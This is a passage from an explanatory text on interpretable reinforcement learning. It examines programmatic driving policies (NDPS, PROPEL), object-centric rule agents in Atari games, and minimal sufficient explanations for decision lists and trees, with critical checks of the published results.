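3. Find a starting program. The algorithm lists *templates*, which are programs with blanks in place of the numbers, and fills in the blanks so that each program imitates the network. It then drives with the resulting programs and keeps the one with the highest return.
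4. Let the current program drive a lap, work out what the network would have done in each situation it reached, and add these pairs to H.
5. Generate neighbouring templates. The algorithm blanks out the numbers in the current program, removes some of its parts and regrows them according to the sketch, trying shorter versions first.
6. Fit the numbers in each neighbouring template to minimise the distance from the network, and keep the closest program.
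7. Measure the return of this program. If it is higher than before, go back to step 4. If not, stop and output the previous program.

Step 4 applies the idea behind DAgger. Step 6 mostly uses *Bayesian optimisation*, which tries some values for the numbers, builds a statistical model of how the distance depends on them, and uses the model to choose the next values.

Unlike ordinary distillation, NDPS uses imitation only to guide its search. It uses the return to choose the starting program and to decide when to stop. Within each round, however, it picks the program closest to the teacher, which need not be the one with the highest return, as Bastani and colleagues' corridor example showed. The search is also local, so it can stop at a program that is better than its neighbours but far from the best one. Verma and colleagues found that the result depended heavily on the starting program, which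 is why step 3 tries a pool of candidates.

### The accelerator program

The Open Racing Car Simulator, or TORCS, is an open-source driving game that researchers often use as a test. The agent had the track to itself, received readings from 29 sensors, and controlled the accelerator and the steering. After training on a track called Aalborg, NDPS produced this program for the accelerator:

IF the track position is between −0.001 and 0.001

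THEN accelerator = 3.97 × (0.44 − r₀) + 0.01 × Σ(0.44 − r) + 48.79 × (r₁ − r₀)

ELSE accelerator = 3.97 × (0.40 − r₀) + 0.01 × Σ(0.40 − r) + 48.79 × (r₁ − r₀)

Here r₀ is the latest engine speed reading, on a scale from 0 to 1; r₁ is the reading before it; and Σ is the sum of the gaps for the last five readings. These constants come from the April 2019 revision of the paper. The program in the 2018 proceedings has the same general shape, but its constants differ (4.92 in place of 3.97, for example) and it adds a fixed amount in each branch. The tables of racing results are the same in both versions.

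At first sight the program is easy to understand. It aims for an engine speed of 0.44 when the car is in the middle of the track and 0.40 when it is not. Suppose that the car is centred and the engine speed has been steady at 0.40. The output is

3.97 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.20 + 48.79 × 0 ≈ 0.16.

The competition manual, *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi, 2013), defines the accelerator's range as 0 (no gas) to 1 (full gas), so the program presses the pedal about a sixth of the way down. This fits the simple reading, since the engine is slightly below its target and the program gives it some gas.

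Now suppose that the engine speed has just risen to 0.40 from a steady 0.39. The output is

3.97 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.24 + 48.79 × (−0.01) ≈ −0.33.

The simulator clips negative values, so the car gets no gas even though the engine is still below its target. The table gives the output for several cases, assuming the engine speed was steady before the latest reading.

| Latest engine speed | Car centred | Car off centre |
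|---|---|---|
| 0.40, steady | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 0.40, just risen from 0.39 | −0.33 | −0.49 |
| 0.40, just fallen from 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The last term dominates because its coefficient is so large. A change of 0.01 in engine speed moves the output by 0.49, while switching branches moves it by only 0.16. A rise of about 0.0033 between two readings, which are 20 milliseconds apart in the competition version of the simulator, is enough to cancel the gas. The middle term hardly matters, since it contributes at most 0.03 in either direction within the normal range of engine speeds, with either target.

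The condition is also narrower than it looks. In Loiacono and colleagues' manual, a track position of 0 is the centre line and ±1 are the edges, so on a track ten metres wide, the car counts as centred only within half a centimetre of the line. A car that weaves at all will spend very little time in the first branch.

A reader who knows all this can work out any single output with a calculator, which nobody could do with the network. Predicting what the car will do over the next few seconds is much harder, because each output changes the engine speed, which changes the next output. Puiutta and Veith's definition of interpretability requires people to be able to predict behaviour, which a short program does not guarantee.

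The program is more informative about the general style of driving. The steering program from the same track is a single PID controller with no branches:

steering = 0.97 × (0 − p₀) + 0.05 × Σ(0 − p) + 49.98 × (p₁ − p₀),

where p is the track position. Together, the two programs read two of the 29 sensors. Neither uses the range finders, which measure the distance to the edge of the track in different directions, so the car cannot slow down for a bend before it gets there. It holds roughly the same engine speed everywhere, and that speed has to be low enough for the sharpest corner. The accelerator program for the easier training track has the same form with targets of 0.64 and 0.60, so a reader can tell without running it that the car will drive with a faster engine there.

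### Lap times and ablations

Verma and colleagues trained on two tracks, CG-Speedway-1 and the more difficult Aalborg. They also removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which were necessary. Each lap time is the average over a three-lap race, and a dash means that twelve hours of searching found no program that could finish the race.

| Version | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
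| Neural teacher | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| NDPS | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| NDPS without IF-THEN branches | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| NDPS without a teacher | 2:07.09 | – |
| NDPS without added situations | – | – |
| NDPS without a sketch | – | – |

The program was slower than its teacher network by 13% on CG-Speedway-1, the easier track, and by 45% on Aalborg. The gap was smaller in the training reward, which depends on speed, staying near the centre line and pointing along the track. The program earned about 3% less reward per step than the network on CG-Speedway-1 (115.32 against 118.39) and about 23% less on Aalborg (54.91 against 71.23).

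Without a teacher, the algorithm had to score programs directly by their return. It found a program for the easier track that took twice as long per lap, and none for Aalborg. Without the added situations, the search had no guidance on what to do once the car drifted off the network's path, and no program finished the race on either track. The search also failed without the sketch, because good programs are extremely rare in the full language.

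Removing the IF-THEN branches made surprisingly little difference. It added 0.04 seconds a lap on CG-Speedway-1 and about 6 seconds, or 4%, on Aalborg. Verma and colleagues treat differences under a second as noise, since the car's starting position can cause them. When lap times are that close, their algorithm is supposed to choose the program with fewer IFs. It should therefore have chosen a program without branches on CG-Speedway-1, but the accelerator program in the paper's appendix for that track has a branch, possibly because the search never compared the two.

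The branches are the part of the program most like the kind of rule in the key-and-door example. On the easier track, the car could drive without them, and the PID formulas controlled nearly all of the driving.

NDPS did less well on three small control tasks. On cart-pole, its best version scored 183.15, short of the 195 that counts as solving the task, while Bastani and colleagues' three-node tree scored the maximum of 200. It did solve Mountain Car, with −108.06 against a threshold of −110, although the network scored −84.73. On Acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing its tip above a certain height, the score was −84.16, compared with −63.17 for the network. One of the Acrobot programs is a single test on one of six sensors:

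IF sensor 5 < −0.1357 THEN action 2 ELSE action 0.

### Smoother steering and blocked sensors

The programs steered much more gently than the networks. The standard deviation of the steering action over a race was 0.13 for the program and 0.60 for the network on CG-Speedway-1, and 0.25 and 0.90 on Aalborg. Steering ranges from −1 to 1, so its standard deviation cannot exceed 1. A value of 0.90 means the network kept the steering close to full left or full right for most of the race.

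Verma and colleagues then made the engine speed and track position sensors unreliable by giving each a fixed probability of returning nothing at each reading. They chose these sensors because the programs depend on them, which should have put the programs at a disadvantage. The table shows how many metres each agent drove before crashing.

| Probability of blocking | Track | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
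| 50% | CG-Speedway-1 | 21 | 1,976 |
| 50% | Aalborg | 71 | 1,477 |
| 90% | CG-Speedway-1 | 17 | 200 |
| 90% | Aalborg | 20 | 287 |

The network crashed almost immediately, even though it had 27 other sensors. Its training had included no missing readings, however, and a network trained with them might have done better. The program did not finish a lap of the 2,588-metre Aalborg track either.

### Unseen tracks

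The paper's most influential result comes from testing each agent on two new tracks about as difficult as the one it had trained on.

| Training track | New track | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | CG track 2 | crashed after 1,608 m | 1:40.57 |
| CG-Speedway-1 | E-Road | crashed after 1,902 m | 1:51.59 |
| Aalborg | Alpine 2 | crashed after 1,688 m | 3:16.68 |
| Aalborg | Ruudskogen | crashed after 3,232 m | 3:19.77 |

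The program finished all four tracks, while the network crashed on every one, though on the 3,274-metre Ruudskogen track it fell just short of a full lap. Verma and colleagues suggest that a well-designed sketch acts as a *regulariser*, a restriction that keeps a learner from fitting its training data too closely.

### The two proved properties

Because the policy is a short program, standard software tools can prove statements about it. The driving network, with three layers of 600 units each, was too large for the verification tools of the time. The best known of these had handled networks up to 300 units wide.

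One property, smoothness, is that two successive accelerator outputs differ by less than 0.49 if the changes between the last six engine-speed readings add up to less than 0.006. A reader can check this by hand for the program printed above. The last term can change by at most 48.79 × 0.006 ≈ 0.29, a switch between branches adds 0.16, and the other terms add less than 0.03, which totals about 0.48. The guarantee is modest, since 0.49 is about half the pedal's travel.

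Verma and colleagues report a similar bound of 0.11 for steering, but the steering programs in the April 2019 revision do not satisfy it. The last coefficients in those programs are 49.98 and 46.51, so a sudden shift of 0.005 in track position would change the steering by more than 0.2. They may have proved the bound for a program with other constants.

The other property bounds the outputs. If the engine speed is between 0 and 1 and the car is on the track, the accelerator output stays between −54.53 and 53.03, and the steering output stays between −101.08 and 101.08. The simulator clips both to a far smaller range, and Verma et al. acknowledge that these bounds are of little use in TORCS. But the bounds show that a statement about every possible input can be proved, which no number of test laps could do.

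### The limits of the method

All the experiments used *symbolic* inputs, which are numbers with a known meaning, such as engine speed. Verma and colleagues expected camera images to raise further difficulties and left them to future work. Their policies are also deterministic, which rules out tasks where an agent does better by acting unpredictably. The researchers claim robustness and transfer only when the sketch, which a person has to write, is well designed.

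An engineer who writes PID controllers into the sketch has already solved a good part of the driving problem, and for many tasks nobody knows a suitable form in advance. More recent methods have the same difficulty. *DiPRL* (2026) warns that if the best strategy needs a feature missing from the method's language, such as a loop, the method may produce a readable program that performs less well.

The paper did not test readability either. It describes interpretability as qualitative and hard to demonstrate by experiment, and calls the programs readable by construction. Its only safeguard for readability is a preference for short programs. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which learns programs for scheduling problems, takes a similar approach, limiting its programs to a depth of four because people find large ones hard to understand.

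### PROPEL: improving the teacher and the program together

NDPS trains its teacher once, without regard to what a program can express. If the network relies on manoeuvres that no program in the sketch can reproduce, the imitation will be poor. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this with a method called PROPEL, which alternates between two steps:

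1. *Update.* Keep the current program π fixed and add a small neural correction f, so that the action is π(s) + λf(s), where λ is a small number. Train f by gradient descent to improve the return.
2. *Project.* Search for a program that imitates this combined policy, collecting new situations along the way as in NDPS. It becomes the next π.

The teacher in each round is a slightly improved version of the current program, so it is easier to imitate than a separately trained network. Verma, Le and colleagues proved that errors from imperfect imitation do not build up from round to round if the cost is a convex function of the policy.

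They also repeated the training 25 times on each of five tracks, which gives a better idea of how reliable NDPS is. The table shows the median lap time in seconds, with the share of runs that crashed in brackets. "Crash" means more than half the runs failed to complete a lap.

| Track | Network | NDPS | PROPEL | Hand-written controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 79 (24%) | 108 (24%) | 94 (4%) | 313 (0%) |
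| E-Road | 90 (28%) | 127 (28%) | 119 (4%) | 323 (0%) |
| Aalborg | 101 (40%) | 163 (40%) | 147 (12%) | 244 (0%) |
| Ruudskogen | crash (68%) | crash (68%) | 125 (16%) | 340 (0%) |
| Alpine-2 | crash (92%) | crash (92%) | 257 (16%) | 403 (0%) |

NDPS crashed exactly as often as the network it imitated, presumably because a network that cannot finish a lap is a poor model to imitate. PROPEL was faster and far more reliable, but on the hardest tracks its reliability came largely from its starting point, the hand-written PID controller in the last column, which drives very slowly and never crashes. When PROPEL started from a trained network instead, it crashed in 48% of runs on Aalborg, 68% on Ruudskogen and 92% on Alpine-2.

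The results on unseen tracks were also weaker than the 2018 paper suggested. With five tracks, there are 20 ways to train on one and drive on another. PROPEL's programs typically finished the unseen track in 10 of these cases, and the networks in 2. When PROPEL produced decision trees instead of programs, the median lap was faster on all five tracks, but the trees finished the unseen track in only 5 cases. Verma, Le and colleagues say that generalisation still has much room for improvement.

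### Did the programs generalise because they were programs?

The acceleration program drives slowly, which makes the car less likely to leave an unfamiliar track. On Aalborg, the 2018 program averaged about 59 km/h and the network 85 km/h. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues suspected that this difference in speed, rather than the use of a program instead of a network, explained the results on unseen tracks. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025), they tested this by training networks to drive more cautiously.

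The reward at each step is

β × v cos θ − |v sin θ| − v|d|,

where v is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track and d is its distance from the centre line. The original experiments used β = 1, and the cautious version uses β = 0.5. For a car that points straight along the track, the reward simplifies to v(β − |d|). If the edge of the track is at d = 1, as in the simulator's own sensor, the original reward encourages speed anywhere on the track. The cautious reward encourages it only in the middle half and penalises it closer to the edges.

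The network, its 29 sensors and the training method were the same type as before. The brackets in the table show how many of the cautious networks that had learned their own track also finished the new one.

| Track | NDPS program | Original network | Cautious network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| CG track 2 | 1:40 | crash | 1:48 (10 of 13) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crash | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
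| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:16 | crash | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crash | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

A neural policy can therefore finish the unseen tracks, so the 2018 comparison does not establish that programs generalise better because they are programs. Among the policies trained on Aalborg, the cautious networks were faster than the program on all three tracks.

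But training them was unreliable. Only 13 of 30 runs learned to complete CG-Speedway-1, and only 4 of 15 learned Aalborg. A test lap on the training track reveals the failures, so someone who wants a working driver can discard them, but this requires extra training runs. The sample behind the 4 out of 4 result is also too small to show much about how often such networks generalise.

Low speed explains the results for CG-Speedway-1 less well. The program was faster on its training track than the cautious networks, at 1:01 compared with 1:17, but it still finished both new tracks, while about a quarter of the cautious networks failed on each. Low speed therefore cannot be the only reason for the program's success. Its restriction to two sensors and a PID formula probably helped too, although nobody has tested a network with the same restriction on these tracks.

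Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that if NDPS and PROPEL could find faster programs for the training tracks, those programs would also fail on new tracks. On this view, the sketch helps the program generalise by preventing it from being optimised too well for the training tracks, and changing the reward can do the same for a network.

They found a similar pattern in grid worlds, where simple networks that received only the neighbouring squares and their own last action learned on grids of at most 12 by 12 and then solved four of five tasks perfectly on grids of 100 by 100. In a parking task, neither networks nor programs in the form of state machines generalised reliably. A later version of the paper, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, concludes that neural policies with a few such modifications can match or exceed programs on all three benchmarks. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution,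 meaning situations unlike those in training.)

### Where programs should still win

Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to generalise better on tasks that need a data structure such as a stack or a queue, which a program can use in a few lines and which networks struggle to learn from data. They complain that the usual benchmarks do not include such tasks. One example is finding the shortest path through a maze with wide corridors. An agent can get out of a narrow maze by following the right-hand wall, with no memory of where it has been, but with wide corridors it has to keep track of the squares it has visited.

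They trained networks with memory on such mazes of 20 by 20 squares. They generated the programs with FunSearch, a method that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score well. After 21 rounds, it had produced breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores a maze outwards from the start and keeps a queue of squares to visit next. The program solved every test maze, including those of 100 by 100 squares. The networks solved about a tenth of the mazes at each size.

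The comparison was uneven. The program reads the position of every wall and the goal and plans the whole route before the agent moves, whereas Rajabpour and colleagues describe a task for an agent that senses only the squares around it. They acknowledge that breadth-first search assumes an agent that can jump around the maze, and they present the experiment as a proof of concept. The comparison also used a single run of FunSearch but 30 training runs for the networks.

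Nobody has to write a sketch when a language model proposes the programs. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write Python programs that control a simulated steel-rolling mill. The model received the simulator's source code, notes on metallurgy and detailed feedback on each attempt. The best program scored 55.5, compared with 41.0 for a simple hand-written one. The model's programs tended towards conventional engineering designs, and the best one includes a proportional controller for temperature, the first term of a PID controller.

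An automatic checker proved key safety properties for all 174 programs the search produced. These properties cover the settings a program chooses, but not the resulting forces. In tests on 81 jobs, the best program exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, compared with 4 for the hand-written one. Under operating conditions outside the range used in the search, it also stopped making progress on the steel, which none of the proved properties ruled out.

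## Choosing the terms in which rules are written

Every method described so far starts from terms chosen in advance. The driving programs combine named sensor readings, and the key-and-door rules combine predicates such as "holding the key". An algorithm can search for the best combination of these terms, but the resulting program or rule is only as readable as the terms themselves.

Suppose a tree for the key-and-door task describes everything by coordinates. One of its rules might be "IF x is less than 3 THEN move left", where x is the agent's column. The rule is precise, but a reader can't tell why column 3 matters. Perhaps the key was usually in the far left corner during training. A rule such as "IF the key is to the left THEN move left" includes the reason, and it applies wherever the agent and the key are.

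The raw data doesn't contain the fact "the key is to the left". Code has to derive it by comparing the two columns, and usually a person decides that the comparison is worth making. Garrido-Merchán defined his predicates by hand, and his algorithm can combine them but cannot add one that is missing.

### Moving to a grid of another size

Garrido-Merchán tested how much the choice of terms matters. He trained networks on the Farama Foundation's key-and-door task, on an 8-by-8 grid, and fitted five student models to each network. One was a rule list in Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules, with predicates such as "facing the door" and "carrying the key". The other four were decision trees, two using the same relational features as the rule list and two using the absolute coordinates of the agent and the objects. He then ran all five on grids of other sizes without retraining.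 The table shows the average return over fifteen runs, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters.

| Policy | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 (training) | 16 × 16 | Median size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 | 12,038 parameters |
| Prolog rule list | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 | 9 rules |
| CART tree, relational | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 | 17 end points |
| VIPER tree, relational | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 | 14 end points |
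| CART tree, coordinates | 0 | 0.612 | 0 | 359 end points |
| VIPER tree, coordinates | 0 | 0.505 | 0 | 387 end points |

The coordinate trees never reached the goal on a new grid, because a test such as "the agent's column is at least 5" describes a different situation once the walls have moved. These trees were also more than twenty times as large as the relational ones, because they have to list positions one by one. The relational trees transferred about as well as the rule list, so transfer depended on the features rather than on the choice between a tree and a list.

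One of the relational predicates accounted for much of the result, though. Like "go towards" in his smaller version of the task, it searches for the shortest path to a named object. "IF there is a path to the goal THEN follow it" can be a single rule on a grid of any size because the search finds the route. The coordinate trees had no built-in search, so the comparison measures the value of a route planner as well as the value of relative positions.

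*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that differ only in the coordinates they receive. The agents were neural networks that received a list of objects in each of 13 Atari games. Some received absolute positions and speeds, and others received positions and speeds relative to a reference object, usually the player's character. On a scale where a human player scores 1, relative coordinates raised the average score from 0.54 to 1.10. Shifting the whole scene without changing its layout halved the performance of agents with absolute coordinates and reduced that of agents with relative coordinates by about 1%.

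A person still has to choose the reference object, and a bad choice removes most of the benefit. In a game of tag, agents averaged 22.4 catches per episode when positions were relative to the player, 1.4 when positions were relative to a fixed landmark, and 1.8 with absolute coordinates.

### Why slanted boundaries need many rules

The coordinate trees are so large partly because they test one column at a time. On a square plot with the agent's column on the horizontal axis and the key's column on the vertical axis, the key is to the left of the agent everywhere below the diagonal from bottom left to top right. Tests on single columns can follow this diagonal only as a staircase of vertical and horizontal lines, which takes many tests. Adding the difference between the two columns as a feature reduces these to a single test.

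The staircase can be exact on a small grid, but not when the features are continuous. Divide each side of the square into B equal intervals, which gives B² cells, and suppose that the rules can place their thresholds only at the edges of these intervals. Every cell then gets a single action. The diagonal runs through B of the cells and cuts each of them in half, so half of each gets the wrong action. If all points in the square are equally likely, the error rate is

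B × (1/B²) × ½ = 1/(2B).

This error is 5% with ten intervals and 2.5% with twenty. A decision list needs about two rules per stair, so halving the error doubles the length of the list.

Dividing each of d features into B intervals gives B^d cells, and the number of cells that a flat, slanted boundary crosses grows as B^(d−1). Garrido-Merchán proved that the error rate for such a boundary is at least c/B, where the constant c depends on the slant and on d. Reducing the error to ε therefore requires B to be at least c/ε, so the number of boundary cells grows as (1/ε)^(d−1). Ignoring constants, ten intervals per feature give 10 boundary cells with two features, 1,000 with four and 10 million with eight.

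He presents B^(d−1) as a lower bound on the number of rules, but his proof counts cells, and one rule can cover many cells. If the boundary is slanted in only two of eight features, a staircase of about 2B rules can follow it. The number of rules can explode mainly when the right action depends on many features at once. Rules that test weighted sums, like ORCAID's, avoid the staircase, but the reader must then interpret the sums.

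### A task without objects

Cart-pole is described by four numbers (the position and speed of the cart and the angle and speed of the pole) rather than by objects such as keys and doors. To apply his method to it, Garrido-Merchán divided each number's range into B intervals and used the thresholds between them as predicates. A score of 475 counts as solving this version of the task, and the neural teachers averaged 490.

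| Intervals per feature | Rules (approximate) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 210 |
| 3 | 34 | 473 |
| 12 | 120 | 480 |

The nine-rule list is easy to read, and it generally pushes the cart in the direction the pole is tipping. But its thresholds are too coarse to keep the pole up for long.

Ordinary decision trees did better than the rule lists in all fifteen runs. The margin averaged 78.5 points for CART and 76.2 for VIPER over six values of B, including the very coarse lists and a dip at B = 4. At B = 12 the lists scored about 480 out of a maximum of 500, so the trees could lead by no more than about 20 points. The lists were smaller than the trees.

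Garrido-Merchán attributes the loss to the list format, since a tree can reuse one test for many of its end points and a list cannot. Moving the thresholds to where a tree would put them did not remove the loss. I doubt that the format is the whole explanation, because Rivest proved that lists can express any yes-or-no tree. Garrido-Merchán's algorithm adds at most three tests to each condition and chooses them greedily, and either restriction could be responsible.

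### From pixels to objects

Rules are even harder to write for images, because a single pixel means almost nothing on its own. Verma and colleagues avoided the problem by using only inputs with a known meaning. If a policy's input comes from a screen or a camera, a system has to find the objects in the image before any rule can refer to them.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents for Atari games that do this in separate stages. They call them SCoBots, short for successive concept bottleneck agents. A *concept bottleneck* is a stage that passes on only named quantities, so nothing else can influence the decision. The stages are:

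1. An extractor turns the latest frames into a list of objects, each with a type, a current and a previous position, a size, a colour and an orientation.
2. A fixed set of functions computes relations from this list, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one of them.
3. A small neural network learns to play the game from these quantities.
4. VIPER distils the network into a decision tree, which then plays the game.

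A person chooses the functions and can delete any object or relation that seems irrelevant. In Skiing, where the player steers between pairs of flags, one decision of the finished tree amounts to steering right if the horizontal distance from the player to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

On nine games, the trees scored about as well as networks trained on pixels, or better. But the researchers gave the trees extra help by removing features they considered unimportant and, in some games, adding their own rewards. In Skiing, both the pixel networks and the SCoBots without this help did worse than random play.

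The tree for Pong showed that the agent positioned its paddle according to the vertical distance to the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball, a fault the researchers had not known about. This strategy works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball so closely that the correlation between their heights is above 0.99. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible, both the SCoBots and the pixel networks dropped to the level of random play. Maps of which parts of the screen mattered to the pixel networks did not reveal the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a sound policy. SCoBots without the opponent in their list of objects could play whether or not the opponent was visible.

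The relations also made the trees play better. Without them, the trees' scores fell on six of the nine games, while the neural agents' scores fell noticeably on only one. A network can compute the difference between two positions internally, but a tree has to approximate it with a step-shaped boundary.

### When the extractor makes mistakes

The main SCoBots experiments used an extractor that reads object positions from the game's memory and is almost never wrong. With real images, a neural network usually has to find the objects, and the readable part of the policy starts from that network's output. A rule about a flag doesn't explain why the system took some group of pixels for a flag. The extractor also determines what the rules can be about. Delfosse and colleagues give the example of Ms. Pac-Man, whose maze can't be described as a list of objects.

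In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) replaced the memory reader with an extractor that learns from unlabelled screen images. The extractor draws boxes around objects, sorts them into types by appearance and tracks them from frame to frame. They distilled the policy into a set of IF-THEN rules that vote on the action, rather than into a tree.

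In Boxing, where the maximum score is 100, the best rule set scored 91.2 with positions from memory and 51.8 with the learned extractor. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the best rule set's score fell only from 15.0 to 14.4, but the other three configurations scored below zero with the learned extractor. Each score is an average over only five games. In Skiing, the extractor classified many of the trees on the slope as the player, and the researchers did not train an agent on that game.

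If the extractor misses an object, the system fills in zeros, which can also be legitimate measurements. If a zero stands for a distance, a rule such as "IF the ball is close THEN move up" will fire when the extractor has missed the ball, and the rule will still look like a good explanation of the move. Grandien and colleagues also acknowledge that their rule sets are long and that several rules with conflicting actions can apply at once, so these policies would not have been easy to read even with flawless extraction.

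Delfosse and colleagues simulated a weaker object extractor by hiding 5% of objects and adding a few pixels of noise to the positions. Agents trained this way did noticeably worse on only one game, Kangaroo. However, the test used neural agents rather than decision trees, and random errors are probably easier to cope with than systematic ones, such as mistaking a tree in the game for the player.

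Other work trains the extractor to improve the policy. *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (2024) introduced INSIGHT, which uses the reward to refine the object coordinates its extractor predicts. INSIGHT outperformed earlier systems of this kind on nine Atari games, and its developers attribute the gain to better coordinates for the objects that matter to the policy. Learning objects from pixels without labels remains difficult. *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (2025) found that learned object descriptions shifted when several objects interacted, and that this was a main cause of unstable training.

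### When a predicate changes its meaning

Even with perfect extraction, each predicate needs a definition, and the right one depends on the game. In Kangaroo, being "left of the ladder" is useful only on the same platform as the ladder, while in Seaquest the submarine can be "left of the diver" at any depth. *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) introduced NUDGE, the predecessor of BlendRL. Both methods fix the predicate definitions before training, whereas *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent learn them.

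In GRAIL, a language model first writes a generic definition of each predicate as a short piece of code. A small neural network then takes the horizontal and vertical offsets between two objects and outputs how true the predicate is, from 0 to 1. Training adjusts this network to raise the return and penalizes departures from the generic definition.

On a version of Kangaroo without enemies, where only the logic rules controlled the agent, it scored about 1,000 with the generic definitions and about 3,600 with the learned ones, close to the 3,683 it scored with definitions written by experts. Without the penalty, it scored only 1,280 with the learned definitions. In the full game, where a neural policy shared control, one GRAIL agent had the highest return, 8,155, but it reached the top of the level 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 times for the agent with expert definitions.

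GRAIL still relies on a language model for the rules and the list of predicates, and on the game's memory for the object positions.

The learned definitions can also differ from what their names suggest. In Skiing, "left of the flag" came to mean left of the flag and still uphill of it, which makes sense because a skier has to steer in advance. In some Kangaroo runs, "left of the ladder" was also true beside an unrelated ladder on another platform. The wording of the rules is the same whether the difference is useful or not, so someone who reads "IF left of the ladder THEN go right" will predict the wrong move on that other platform, and can discover the mistake only by plotting where on the screen the predicate is true.

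## Explaining a single decision with a rule

A reader can explain one decision of a rule-based policy by finding the rule that fired and reading its condition. If the agent in the key-and-door task is carrying the key and walks towards the locked door, the rule that fired is the third in the list, "IF holding the key THEN go towards the door". The explanation is that the agent went towards the door because it was holding the key.

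The rule is correct for that move but false in general. If the door is already open, an agent holding the key goes to the goal. If the door is locked and the agent is next to it, the agent opens it. Someone who learned the rule from this one explanation would predict the wrong action in both situations.

### Conditions that a rule inherits

The explanation is misleading because the third rule applies only when the first two do not. The rule's full condition is that the agent is holding the key, the door is not open, and the agent is not at the door.

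The last rule, "ELSE go towards the key", has no condition of its own, but it inherits three:

door not open AND NOT (holding the key AND at the door) AND NOT holding the key.

The second of the three inherited conditions is redundant here. An agent without the key cannot be at the door with the key, so the second rule fails whenever the third one does. The full condition is that the door is not open and the agent does not have the key. Someone who listed all three inherited conditions might think that the agent's position mattered too.

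A list of four rules is easy to simplify by hand, but learned lists can be much longer. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) reports lists of up to 2,055 rules, trained on public classification datasets with a standard algorithm. The last rule in the longest list applies only when the conditions of more than 2,000 earlier rules are all false.

### Minimal sufficient conditions

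A *sufficient condition* for a decision is a set of facts about the current situation that fixes the action whatever else changes. If s is the current situation and E is a set of its features, E is sufficient when

π(x) = π(s) for every situation x that agrees with s on the features in E.

A sufficient condition is *minimal* if dropping any fact would make it insufficient. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) calls such a condition an "abductive explanation." One decision can have several of these, with different lengths, and the paper reserves "minimum-size" for the one with the fewest facts.

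For the agent carrying the key to the door, all three facts are necessary. If the agent didn't have the key, it would go and get it. If the door were open, it would go to the goal, and if it were at the door, it would stop and open it. For an agent walking to the goal, "the door is open" alone is sufficient.

A sufficient condition can also consist of facts that the fired rule never mentions. Suppose a delivery robot follows this list:

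1. IF the battery is low AND the charger is far away THEN wait.
2. IF the path is clear THEN advance.
3. ELSE wait.

Suppose the battery is low, the charger is far away and there is an obstacle on the path. The first rule fires, so the robot seems to wait because its battery is low. But the obstacle alone also guarantees that it waits, because it prevents the second rule from firing and the other two rules both lead to waiting. A technician who recharged the battery would find that the robot still didn't move. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva give an abstract rule list with the same structure.

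The definition covers every combination of facts, including ones that never occur. Suppose the door in the key-and-door task always starts locked and the agent can never lose the key. An agent without the key then always faces a closed door, so "not holding the key" is enough in practice to determine its action. The definition still also requires "the door is not open", unless someone specifies which situations are possible.

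### Redundant tests in a decision tree

Each path in a decision tree lists every test that led to the action, but some of those tests may be irrelevant to the decision.

Suppose a car brakes if the light is red or an obstacle is close. A decision tree for this policy first tests whether the light is red. If it is, the car brakes. If not, the tree tests for a close obstacle, and the car brakes if there is one and drives on otherwise. When the light is green and an obstacle is close, the path through the tree gives the explanation "the light is not red and an obstacle is close". The first condition is irrelevant to this decision because the car would also have braked at a red light, but the tree needs to test the light for other situations.

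Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, use the same function, "x₁ or x₂", as their simplest example. They also show that the number of unnecessary tests on a path can grow without limit. For example, a policy might act if x₁ and x₂ are both true, or x₃ and x₄ are both true, and so on for n features. Some paths in its tree test all n features, although two of them are enough to determine the action. Pruning does not help, because removing any node would make the tree wrong for some states.

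The tree for the key-and-door task has no redundant tests. Its four paths end in four different actions, so a different result on any test would change the action. Tests can be redundant when several paths end in the same action. Paths must share actions in a tree as large as Bastani and colleagues' 769-node policy for Pong, because the game has only a few actions.

Izza and colleagues measured how common redundancy is by training trees on public datasets with two tools. On average, 32% of the paths from one tool and 47% from the other contained at least one redundant test. In a longer study, *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) found redundant tests even in trees that other researchers had optimised for size and in example trees from textbooks. These trees classify data, but the same logic applies to trees that control agents.

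### What it costs to find them

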